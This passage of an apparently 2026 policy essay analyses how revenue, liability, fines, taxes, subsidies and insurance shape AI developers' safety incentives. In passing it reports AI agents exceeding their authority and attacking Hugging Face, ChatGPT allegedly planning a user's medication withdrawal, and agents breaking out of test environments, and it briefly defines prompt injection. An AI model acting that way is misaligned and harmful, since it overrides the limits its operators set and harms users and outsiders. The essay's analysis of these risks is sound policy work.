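These decisions show that developers will sometimes accept delays for safety, but not how much they would give up. OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, despite the August pauses. If a two-week training pause delayed the next model by two weeks, it would cost at most about 4% of that model's first-year revenue, and less if customers kept using the old one. Anthropic was also holding back some of its work around the same time, which probably reduced the competitive disadvantage to both companies.

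The companies' motives are also hard to separate. An agent that exceeds its authority could damage a customer's systems, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI also faced official investigations, and its staff may have thought the model was too dangerous to release.

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes his argument that "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The racing model helps explain why he addressed the whole industry. A developer that slows down alone bears the cost and may only hand the lead to a less careful rival.

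OpenAI also postponed its stock-market listing. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the delay was to address safety concerns. AI shares had been falling, which was another reason to wait.

### Revenue after the incidents

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Business Today, and $33.2 billion in the first nine months, according to Moran. It therefore earned about $16.9 billion in the third quarter, when it disclosed the breaches, more than in the previous two quarters combined. Revenue reportedly grew around 45% that quarter, which implies a rise of about $5.3 billion, after a rise of about $7 billion in the second quarter.

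The figures for OpenAI are less reliable. The Business Times reported on 13 August that the company's annualised revenue exceeded $40 billion, and on 29 September Axios, citing unnamed people, put it near $70 billion. Annualised revenue multiplies a short period's sales up to a full year, so GPT-6 Astra's launch in September could have greatly affected the second figure.

Anthropic's revenue growth doesn't show how much the incidents cost it, because nobody knows what revenue would have been without them. If revenue would otherwise have grown by 50% in the third quarter instead of 45%, the incidents cost Anthropic about $600 million, even though revenue rose by billions. But the slowdown had several other possible causes, so the incidents may have cost it little.

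While demand exceeds supply, Anthropic can lose a customer over a safety incident and sell that customer's computing capacity to someone else, so its revenue stays the same. The loss appears only when capacity catches up with demand. Customers with annual contracts may also wait until renewal to leave. Both leading suppliers had incidents within a few weeks, so a customer who wanted a safer supplier had no obvious choice.

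Revenue also leaves out the costs of the pauses, the investigations and any later damages. To measure the effect on sales, a researcher could compare renewal rates between customers that let AI agents use sensitive systems and customers that use AI only to draft text. If the incidents drove customers away, the first group should have renewed at a lower rate.

### What investors paid for

Anthropic completed its share sale on 18 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share, above the expected range of $70 to $78. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and the next day the shares opened at $111.50, which raised its value to around $2 trillion.

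HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing gave investors a detailed description of the technology's risks, including catastrophic or existential risks to society. US law requires companies to disclose material risks when they sell shares, so the description doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks those harms are.

A company can also have a high share price while posing a large risk to other people. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of harm and makes a $2 trillion company worthless. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $20 billion, or 1% of the company's value. Investors could price their own risk perfectly and still pay almost full price for the shares.

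Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against responsible AI development. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this obligation could lead some investors to discount the stock. Strong investor demand gives no sign of a large discount, but there is no otherwise identical conventional company to compare Anthropic with.

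Anthropic's IPO could make it either more or less cautious. The company received about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That is more than its compute commitments for the coming year, so it can better afford to delay a release. But the co-founders each kept shares worth more than $18 billion, and a 1% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $180 million.

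On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Unlike the policy change reported in February, this promise has no exception for a close race. Anthropic has not yet had to keep the promise when a rival was about to overtake it and only Anthropic had a reason to stop.

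### Why customers punish some accidents more than others

Customers have much more reason to avoid a product that might harm them than one that might harm a stranger. Suppose 1,000 companies each pay $100,000 a year for an AI agent, and a fault gives each of them a 1% chance of losing data worth $2 million, an expected loss of $20,000. If they know about the fault, they will each pay $20,000 less, and the developer will lose $20 million in revenue. It would therefore profit from spending $5 million on a repair.

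Now suppose the agent has the same chance of destroying an outsider's data instead. If customers bear only 5% of the harm, through legal claims or bad publicity, each will pay $1,000 less. The developer loses only $1 million, so the $5 million repair is no longer profitable, even though the expected harm is still $20 million.

Customers are also more likely to notice their own losses than harm to outsiders. A company knows when its database disappears, but may never learn that its supplier's model helped a criminal elsewhere. Even a buyer who cares about outsiders has little influence alone. If one of the 1,000 companies switches supplier, it bears the whole cost, while the developer loses 0.1% of its revenue.

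Some accidents that hurt outsiders also worry customers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a company that read about the attack could reasonably ask whether a similar agent would respect the limits on the company's own network. Customers therefore have a reason to pay for agents that stay within their authority.

Customers have much less reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons. Nearly all of the benefit goes to other people, while customers have harmless questions refused and face the kind of data-retention rule that Anthropic dropped after businesses objected.

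## Can liability, fines and taxes make developers pay for harm?

Liability can make an AI developer pay for an accident if victims can trace the harm to the developer and it can afford the damages. It works much less well for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Fines do not require a victim, but the European Union's maximum fine is a small share of revenue for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. A tax can charge developers for the largest risks before anything goes wrong, if a government can estimate those risks.

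### What courts need to know

Under strict liability, a developer pays for every accident it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell points out that a court applying strict liability needs to measure only the harm, but a court applying negligence must also work out the best level of care and find out what the firm did. To determine that level for advanced AI, judges would need to know how much each safeguard lowers the chance of an accident, which developers don't know themselves.

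Some precautions are hard for a court to check. A court can learn from logs whether a filter was running, but not how attentively employees read the results of safety tests. Suppose more attentive reading costs 1 a year and lowers the remaining expected harm in the one-firm example from 5 to 3. Under strict liability, the firm does the reading because it spends 1 to avoid 2 in expected damages. Under negligence, the firm gains nothing from the reading because it already meets the standard that the court can check.

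Users can prevent accidents too, but a user who always receives full compensation has no reason to be careful. Courts can therefore deny compensation to careless victims, a defence called contributory negligence. This gives both sides a reason to take care, but a careful user still has no reason to use a risky system less. Shavell shows that no liability rule based only on care can lead both developers to deploy the right amount and users to use the system the right amount. Both would choose correctly if the developer paid the state for the harm instead of the victims, but the victims would then go uncompensated.

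Negligence is the usual rule in the United States. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, explains that courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants them to apply it to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares this to using dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where the person responsible must pay for injuries even after taking reasonable precautions. The "uncommon" requirement could become an obstacle as more companies develop and use such systems, though Shavell argues that courts should not insist on it.

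### Harm that never reaches the developer

Some injurers never appear in court, which Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call the "disappearing defendant" problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. People harmed by AI may not know that a model was involved, and even if they do, they may be unable to prove that it caused the harm.

Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful frauds a year, and a new AI model raises the number to 130. The model caused 30 frauds, but the chance that it caused any particular one of the 130 is 23%. If courts require each victim to show that the model was more likely than not the cause, every claim fails and the developer pays nothing. If the model instead raised the number to 250, the chance would be 60%. All 250 victims could then win, and the developer would pay for 100 frauds that would have happened anyway.

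The lawsuits against OpenAI show how hard it can be to prove causation. In one, the parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication in about 25 days and dismissed her symptoms as she followed it. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026), the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, and tests found a low level of her medication. These findings fit the parents' account but do not prove that ChatGPT's answers caused her death.

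OpenAI disputes causation in a case brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company argues his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. If this defence succeeds, OpenAI will bear less of the cost of failing to protect vulnerable users, even though it can predict that it will have some.

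Small losses spread over many people also tend to go uncompensated. If a fraud takes $20 from each of 10 million people, the total harm is $200 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $20. A class action or a lawsuit by a state can combine the claims, but both still need evidence that connects the losses to the developer.

Delay weakens the incentive further. If a firm discounts future costs by 10% a year, damages due in ten years count for 39% as much as damages due today, unless the court adds interest. The product may also have stopped earning money by then. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Wan had used, from ChatGPT the day after her estimated death in February 2026, and her parents sued in October.

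### Losses larger than the firm

A judgment-proof firm ignores any damages beyond its assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that considers building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only $100 million, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk, and it may spend too little on safety.

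Suppose an AI company has $100 billion to lose and a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company expects to pay only $1 billion, or 10% of that. It would behave the same way if the possible harm were $100 billion or $100 trillion, because it can't lose more than $100 billion.

Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk, preventing $5 billion of expected harm a year. It would be worth up to that much to society. Under strict liability, it would save the company only $500 million. Under negligence, it could save $1 billion, because a company that takes the required care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. An $800 million safeguard would therefore be worthwhile for the company under negligence but not under strict liability. A $3 billion safeguard would not be worthwhile for the company under either rule.

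The same is true in the one-firm example, where the safeguards cost 4. The firm must have at least 267 to lose before it will install them under strict liability, but only 200 under a negligence rule that requires them, because a 2% chance of losing 200 is an expected loss of 4. This lower threshold partly offsets the advantages of strict liability, but only if courts know which safeguards to require.

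These incentives depend on everything the owners could lose, not just the company's cash. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion after its stock-market listing. If a $1 trillion disaster also destroyed the company, its shareholders would lose more than the victims. The judgment-proof problem starts at about $2 trillion of harm for a company of that size, but at $500 million for a start-up worth that much. A large company could try to limit its exposure by putting its riskiest system in a subsidiary with few assets.

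Regulators could require firms to hold a minimum level of assets before running a dangerous system. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules can improve firms' decisions but may exclude some firms whose activities would have been worthwhile. No minimum that a developer could meet would cover the worst AI disasters in full, and compulsory insurance, the article's other remedy, has the same limit.

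### Weil's punitive damages

In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. He proposes making developers pay before such a catastrophe happens. If a developer causes a smaller accident that reveals the risk, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, which describes a talk by Weil, lists two other parts of his framework: strict liability, and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

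Each year, the $100 billion company expects to pay $1 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm, so it ignores the other $9 billion. Suppose the same weaknesses give it a 20% chance each year of a smaller accident that does $100 million of harm. If the court adds $45 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the company expects to pay another 20% × $45 billion = $9 billion a year. It then has a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe, even though it couldn't pay for one.

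This works only if smaller accidents are common enough. The next table shows what the company would expect to pay at different frequencies, given that it has only $100 billion. The table leaves out the $100 million in ordinary damages and the possibility of two accidents in one year.

| Yearly chance of a smaller accident | Punitive damages needed | Expected punitive payment per year |
|---|---|---|
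| 20% | $45 billion | $9 billion |
| 9% | $100 billion | $9 billion |
| 5% | $180 billion | $5 billion |
| 1% | $900 billion | $1 billion |

Below 9%, the company is judgment-proof again. Some catastrophes may also come without warning. For example, a model could help somebody make a biological weapon without first causing a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit.

The court also has to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. If it estimates the yearly chance at 0.1% instead of the true 1%, it will add only $4.5 billion, and the company will expect to pay about $1.9 billion a year in total. If it estimates 5%, it will award more than the company has. The company then faces a 20% chance of bankruptcy each year and expects to lose about $21 billion, twice the true expected harm, so it might give up a system that was worth running.

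A third difficulty is that the company could prevent the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. If a $1 billion filter stopped all of them, the company would save $9 billion a year in expected punitive damages. Expected harm would fall by only $20 million, and society would lose the warning those accidents provide. Weil accepts this objection in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes basing the damages heavily on elasticity, meaning how much the risk of catastrophe falls when a developer reduces a particular kind of smaller harm. Punitive damages might then be large when an agent breaks out of its test environment and small when a chatbot gets a drug dose wrong. This is reasonable in principle, but the court would have to estimate another number without data.

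Weil also acknowledges that US law would have to change, because it generally requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, while the punitive award in the example is 450 times the harm. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Liability has the advantage that nobody has to decide in advance which safeguards work. But for the largest risks, Weil's version gives courts much the same task as a regulator, because they have to estimate the chance of disaster.

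### Lawsuits and investigations

Most of the accidents that led to lawsuits against OpenAI harmed ChatGPT's own users. By November 2025, families had filed four wrongful-death suits, according to a New York Times report that Hindustan Times cites. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more negligence suits in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Other cases concern people who were not OpenAI customers, such as the victims of a ChatGPT user who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University.

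On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the claims resemble those that Meta had settled with states in August over teenagers' use of social media. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, summarise the allegation that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. Because such a claim concerns design and marketing, a state may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

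Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that the state wants at least $2.035 billion, plus civil penalties for each wilful violation of its trade practices law. The $2.035 billion reflects the number of children in Oregon who use ChatGPT or have access to it. It is about 3% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, if the $70 billion Axios reported in September is right. But Oregon has only a little over 1% of the US population, so if every state won damages at the same rate, the total would be more than $150 billion.

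The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent both companies civil subpoenas in mid-October, as the agency confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the FTC reportedly also wants testimony from top executives (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*).

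The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for any harm if the tests result in hacks. That would be close to strict liability for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. It would also remove one of the hardest problems of proof, because a developer has detailed records of what its agents did in a test.

None of these sums or demands is a penalty. Oregon still has to prove its claim, and a subpoena only requires a company to hand over information. But a claim can affect a company before any judgment, through legal fees and the chance of losing. If OpenAI thought Oregon had a 10% chance of winning the full amount, the suit would add about $200 million to its expected costs.

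A copyright case provides a much firmer figure. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle it, and DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* listed the settlement among the company's obligations in November 2025. The settlement equals about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which shows that private claims can be large enough to matter to a developer. But copyright owners have two advantages that victims of an AI accident usually lack. They can identify their own books, and US law lets many of them claim a set amount per work without proving a loss.

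### Fines and exclusion from the market

A fine can punish a company for breaking a safety rule even if nobody has been hurt. Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

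The law uses turnover in the preceding financial year, which makes a big difference for a company growing as fast as Anthropic:

| Anthropic's revenue | Amount | 3% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, the basis for a fine in 2026 | $4.6 billion | $138 million |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | $35 billion | $1.05 billion |
| 2026, if the fourth quarter only matches the third | $50 billion | $1.5 billion |

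Zvi Mowshowitz takes the $35 billion figure from Anthropic's stock-market filing. It is a useful measure of the company's size, but it is not the legal basis for a fine. The cap was about 0.3% of what Anthropic was on course to earn in 2026.

Whether a $1.05 billion fine is less than a year's profit for Anthropic depends on how one measures profit. The company's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter was $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%, according to a filing cited in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Business Standard had earlier reported a margin of over 11% for that quarter. Asianet Newsable gives a margin of about 10% for the first half of the year, which brings adjusted profit over nine months to roughly $4.1 billion. The fine would take about a quarter of that. But adjusted figures leave out some costs, and with those included, Anthropic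 made an operating loss of $1.3 billion over the same nine months.

A fine deters only if its amount multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the cost of the safeguard. Running the 2026 classifiers costs a company of Anthropic's size about $140 million a year. A fine at the 2026 cap of $138 million would barely have offset that cost, even if detection were certain. With a cap of $1.5 billion, a detection probability above about 9% is enough. But a single fine of 3% of last year's revenue cannot outweigh a safeguard that costs 5% of this year's revenue unless revenue has fallen sharply.

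Losing access to the European market could cost a provider far more than a fine. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that fails to comply risks a further fine. A company with $35 billion in revenue, a fifth of it from the EU, and a gross margin of 85% would lose about $6 billion in gross profit from a year's exclusion, nearly six times the maximum fine. Two months' exclusion would cost about as much as the maximum fine.

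The loss would be smaller if the company could sell the same computing capacity elsewhere, as Anthropic probably could while demand exceeds supply. It would be larger if European customers signed long contracts with a competitor during the exclusion. A provider can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but exclusion removes the revenue from unsafe deployment.

### Corrective taxes

A corrective tax charges a company in advance for the harm it is expected to do to others. In the one-firm example, the government would charge 20 a year for deploying without safeguards and 5 for deploying with them. Safe deployment would then earn 51 and unsafe deployment 40, just as under full liability. A flat tax of 20 on every deployment would give the company no reason to install the safeguards.

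The tax's advantage over liability is greatest for disasters that a company could never pay for. The company with $100 billion would owe $10 billion a year in tax for its 1% chance of doing $1 trillion in harm. If the safeguard halved the risk, the tax would fall to $5 billion, so the company would be willing to pay up to $5 billion for the safeguard, compared with $500 million under strict liability. This would be true whether or not small accidents gave any warning. But if the government thought the risk was 0.1%, the safeguard would cut the tax by only $500 million, and the incentive would be no stronger than under strict liability.

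### Subsidies for safety

In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 SMU Law Review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel prefer to start with subsidies. They say AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. In their view, rules that would force labs to bear the risks are largely unavailable, because policymakers see them as holding back only US firms. They propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure products, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. They aim to make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

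A research credit by itself has a small effect on deployment. In the one-firm example, suppose half of the 2 in extra running costs pays for safety research. A 25% credit saves the firm 0.25, which lowers the safety tax from 4 to 3.75 and the required ℓ from 0.27 to 0.25. The firm may do more research and still release its system without applying the results.

ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) proposes a credit of that size for AI security research, available to companies that spend more than they did the year before, publish their findings when it is safe to do so, and maintain a public policy on managing the risks of their models. If a company raises its spending from $500 million to $600 million, a credit that covers only the increase gives it $25 million, and nothing the next year unless it spends still more. A credit that covers all $600 million gives it $150 million, much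 of it for research the company would have done anyway.

Incentives for customers act more directly on the choice between safe and unsafe deployment. Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, suggests a tax credit for people who buy AI products with a safety certificate, similar to tax breaks for energy-efficient goods. If this let the firm in the example charge 5% more for the safe system, safe deployment would earn 60.9, compared with 60 for unsafe deployment, even with no liability. The certificate would have to reflect actual safety, however. Arbel warns of "safety-washing", where companies claim the benefits for work that does little for safety, and suggests requiring detailed documentation and using industry benchmarks to limit it.

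Subsidies can also encourage too much activity. In the earlier example of a firm that launches in many countries, a safe launch is worthwhile only where revenue is above about 48. With no liability and a subsidy of 4 for installing the safeguards, the firm would launch wherever revenue was above about 39. All the systems would have safeguards, but some would still do more harm than good.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han et al., 2021) models a technology race in which developers can follow safety precautions or skip them to move faster. In this model, punishment can slow down unsafe developers, but it can also reduce innovation through over-regulation. In several of the scenarios, rewarding safe developers avoids this problem and speeds up development while keeping it safe. The rewards need to depend on what developers do, since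 Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer just because it is somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often be harmful.

### Limiting early use

Taxes and punitive damages both require an estimate of the risk, and a government may get a better one by first letting companies use a new technology in only a few places. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a society that learns over time how dangerous a technology is, and they find that the best policy is to adopt it gradually. In their model, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly.

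An invented example shows why. A new system earns $10 billion a year if companies use it everywhere, but it has a 20% chance of being dangerous and doing $100 billion of harm in its first year. After that year, everyone knows whether it is dangerous, and companies withdraw it if it is. The table compares an immediate launch with a one-year trial in a tenth of the market, which produces a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of any harm.

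| | Year 1 benefit | Year 1 expected harm | Year 2 expected benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch everywhere | 10 | 20 | 8 | −2 |
| Trial first | 1 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

The trial is worth $9 billion more to society than the immediate launch. But a developer that pays for none of the harm expects to earn $18 billion from the immediate launch and only $9 billion from the trial. It would choose the trial only if it paid for more than half of the harm. If it paid for less, the government would have to require the trial.

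The trial also has to reveal the danger. If it detected a dangerous system only half the time, there would still be a 10% chance of launching one everywhere in the second year. The expected harm of $10 billion would then exceed the expected benefit of $9 billion, so a trial that found no danger would not justify a full launch. This is a serious problem for AI systems that behave differently once they have more users or access to more important systems.

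## Can insurers make unsafe AI too expensive to deploy?

Insurers can make unsafe AI more expensive by charging careless developers higher premiums. They can also block a deployment by refusing to insure it, if a law or contract requires cover. Insurers currently have little of this power over the largest AI developers, which don't have to insure against catastrophes and couldn't buy enough cover if they wanted to. Smaller companies that use AI are easier to influence, because they may lose customers or loans without insurance.

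### How a premium changes the calculation

If an accident has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion in harm, an insurer that covers it expects to pay out an average of $20 million a year, so it has to charge at least that much. The insured company pays the premium every year, whether or not an accident happens, so its current managers have to budget for a loss that might come long after they have left.

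This matters most for a judgment-proof firm. A start-up with $500 million to lose would expect to pay only $5 million a year for that 1% risk. Safeguards that cost $8 million a year and halve the risk would prevent $10 million in expected harm but save the start-up only $2.5 million, so it wouldn't install them. If the law requires it to buy $2 billion of cover, and the insurer charges $10 million a year with the safeguards and $20 million without them, installing them saves the start-up $2 million a year after their cost, or $1 million if it also has to pay $1 million for an inspection. Without the legal requirement, it wouldn't buy the policy, because it would pay $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $5 million.

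Even without an exact price for the risk, an insurer can refuse to cover a start-up that lacks safeguards, or reject a claim if the start-up switched them off. Where cover is compulsory, a refusal stops the deployment.

Moral hazard can cancel these benefits. If the insurer charges $20 million whether or not the safeguards are running, the start-up has no reason to spend anything on them. Without insurance, it would have spent up to $2.5 million on reducing the risk.

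A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, restores some of the incentive. But with a deductible of $100 million, halving the risk saves the start-up only $500,000 a year. The deductible would have to be $1.6 billion, more than the start-up has, before the $8 million safeguards were worth buying.

Even a perfectly accurate premium changes little for a developer that could pay the full $2 billion itself. The developer already expects to lose $20 million a year without the safeguards and $10 million with them, and the insurer charges it the same amounts. Insurance makes such a developer safer only if the insurer judges the risk better than the developer does, or takes precautions that the developer would not take on its own.

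### Trout's two steps

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) offers a way to tell when insurance will reduce harm. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, so he has a professional interest in the answer, but he states that the company did not fund the research.

He first looks for reasons why companies take too little care without insurance. If they already took the right amount, an insurer could not improve on it, and moral hazard could make things worse. The possible reasons include limited assets, the expectation of a government bailout, pressure to beat rivals, and overconfidence. Safety research has a further problem because competitors can copy results that one company paid for.

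The second step is to ask whether insurers have the means and the motive to correct the problem:

| | Insurers do more to prevent losses when | They do less when |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | A few large companies can supply detailed records | Many small customers would each need an inspection |
| Risk | A single accident could cost the insurer a great deal | Claims arrive decades later, or the technology changes quickly |
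| Insurer | It specialises in one industry, or its policyholders own it | It belongs to the company it insures |
| Insurance market | One insurer keeps the benefit of its safety work | Rivals can offer lower premiums to clients it has made safer |

Trout expects insurance to help most against catastrophic non-product accidents, which harm outsiders. Customers already give companies a reason to prevent product accidents, and companies soon learn their risks from frequent small accidents. They can't learn about rare disasters this way, and managers tend to treat very small probabilities as zero. Preventing an accident that may never happen also wins few customers. Studies of pollution insurance that he cites are broadly consistent with this. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced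 harm.

He was surprised to find that limited assets were not the main problem for the leading AI developers. A company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, and he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic has since raised about $79 billion in its share sale. He did not think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash.

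If he is right, charging an accurate premium will not be enough. The insurer would also have to set safety rules, inspect the developers and pay for research. Trout thinks it would be willing to, because it has no stake in which developer wins the race and cares only about claims.

### A narrow mandate

Trout proposes requiring a few frontier AI developers to insure against specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or AI help with a biological weapon. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer. The developer could not use a captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers only it, because a captive would overlook the same risks as its owner.

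He thinks a broad mandate would achieve much less. If thousands of companies each had to carry $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accidents, insurers would compete for customers, exclude the worst risks where the law let them, and wait for claims data before doing much about safety. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own.

No insurer is likely to offer the cover that the narrow mandate requires. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to sell policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the maximum payout, compared with the 0.3–3% that technology companies typically pay to insure against professional errors. He expects the market to fail above about $500 million. He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they didn't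 form one, the government would force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly.

Insurance cover of $2 billion would cost $120–200 million a year at rates of 6–10%, or at most 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue over the past twelve months. This would not make unsafe deployment unprofitable, but it could help safe deployment earn more. If a developer with safeguards paid 6% and one without them paid 10%, the safe developer would save $80 million a year, more than half of the estimated $140 million a year that classifiers cost a company of Anthropic's size. With $4 billion of cover at the same rates, the saving would pay for the classifiers.

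A mutual would give developers a reason to watch one another. Suppose five of them share every loss equally, and one causes a $2 billion disaster. Each pays $400 million, so every member wants the other four to be careful and has a reason to let the mutual's inspectors examine its own work. But the developer that caused the disaster also pays only $400 million, a fifth of what it would have paid alone. The mutual therefore has to charge careless members more, which requires the members to agree on who is careless.

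Five members are also too few to spread a rare loss. If each has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $2 billion disaster, the mutual needs premiums of about $100 million a year, and a disaster in the first year would leave it $1.9 billion short. It would need capital from its members or insurance of its own.

The liability rule matters too. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by what the rest of its industry does. An insurer that covers the whole industry could then keep claims down by discouraging companies from adopting better safeguards, since any company that adopted one would make the others look negligent. Trout therefore prefers clear, strict liability, which leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvring.

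### What cyber insurance achieved

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can do what this plan requires. Their August 2025 paper draws on the record of cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. According to Trout, they argue that cyber insurers have struggled to judge how secure a particular company is, so they base premiums mostly on facts that are easy to check, such as the company's size and industry. Insurers of AI developers would face the same difficulty with a newer technology.

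A premium based only on size, like the flat tax described earlier, gives a company no reason to install safeguards. Trout replies that even a crude premium discourages excessive deployment, which he considers part of the problem. But such a premium would also discourage careful companies.

His other reply is that insurers can set conditions for coverage even when they can't price the risk accurately. Many cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for proof of identity beyond a password. An insurer could similarly require AI companies to protect their systems against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material that a model reads. Such conditions work for known safeguards that an inspector can check. A condition against an agent exceeding its authority would be harder to write, because developers don't yet know how to prevent that reliably.

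Schwarcz and Wolff also find that cyber insurance can increase harm. Insurers hire lawyers to limit a client's liability after a breach, and the lawyers may conceal damaging information that would have helped prevent the next breach. An AI insurer could likewise save money by keeping the cause of an accident secret.

Cyber insurers have at least set premiums high enough to cover most large incidents. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion, yet US cyber insurers spent only 32.4% of that year's premiums on claims. Trout concludes that their pricing works in aggregate, though he acknowledges that it relies on many exclusions and reveals little about whether each client pays the right price. An insurer can profit from pricing that works in aggregate without making any client safer.

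Insurers may find AI harder to price because it changes so fast. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, agents would handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy. The report, whose contributors include insurers and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends basing premiums on tests of current systems instead of waiting for years of claims data.

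### Cover for developers and cover for users

A company that uses AI may already have some insurance for it without knowing. Most business policies predate generative AI and don't mention it, so they neither explicitly cover nor exclude its errors. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk falls under such policies, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

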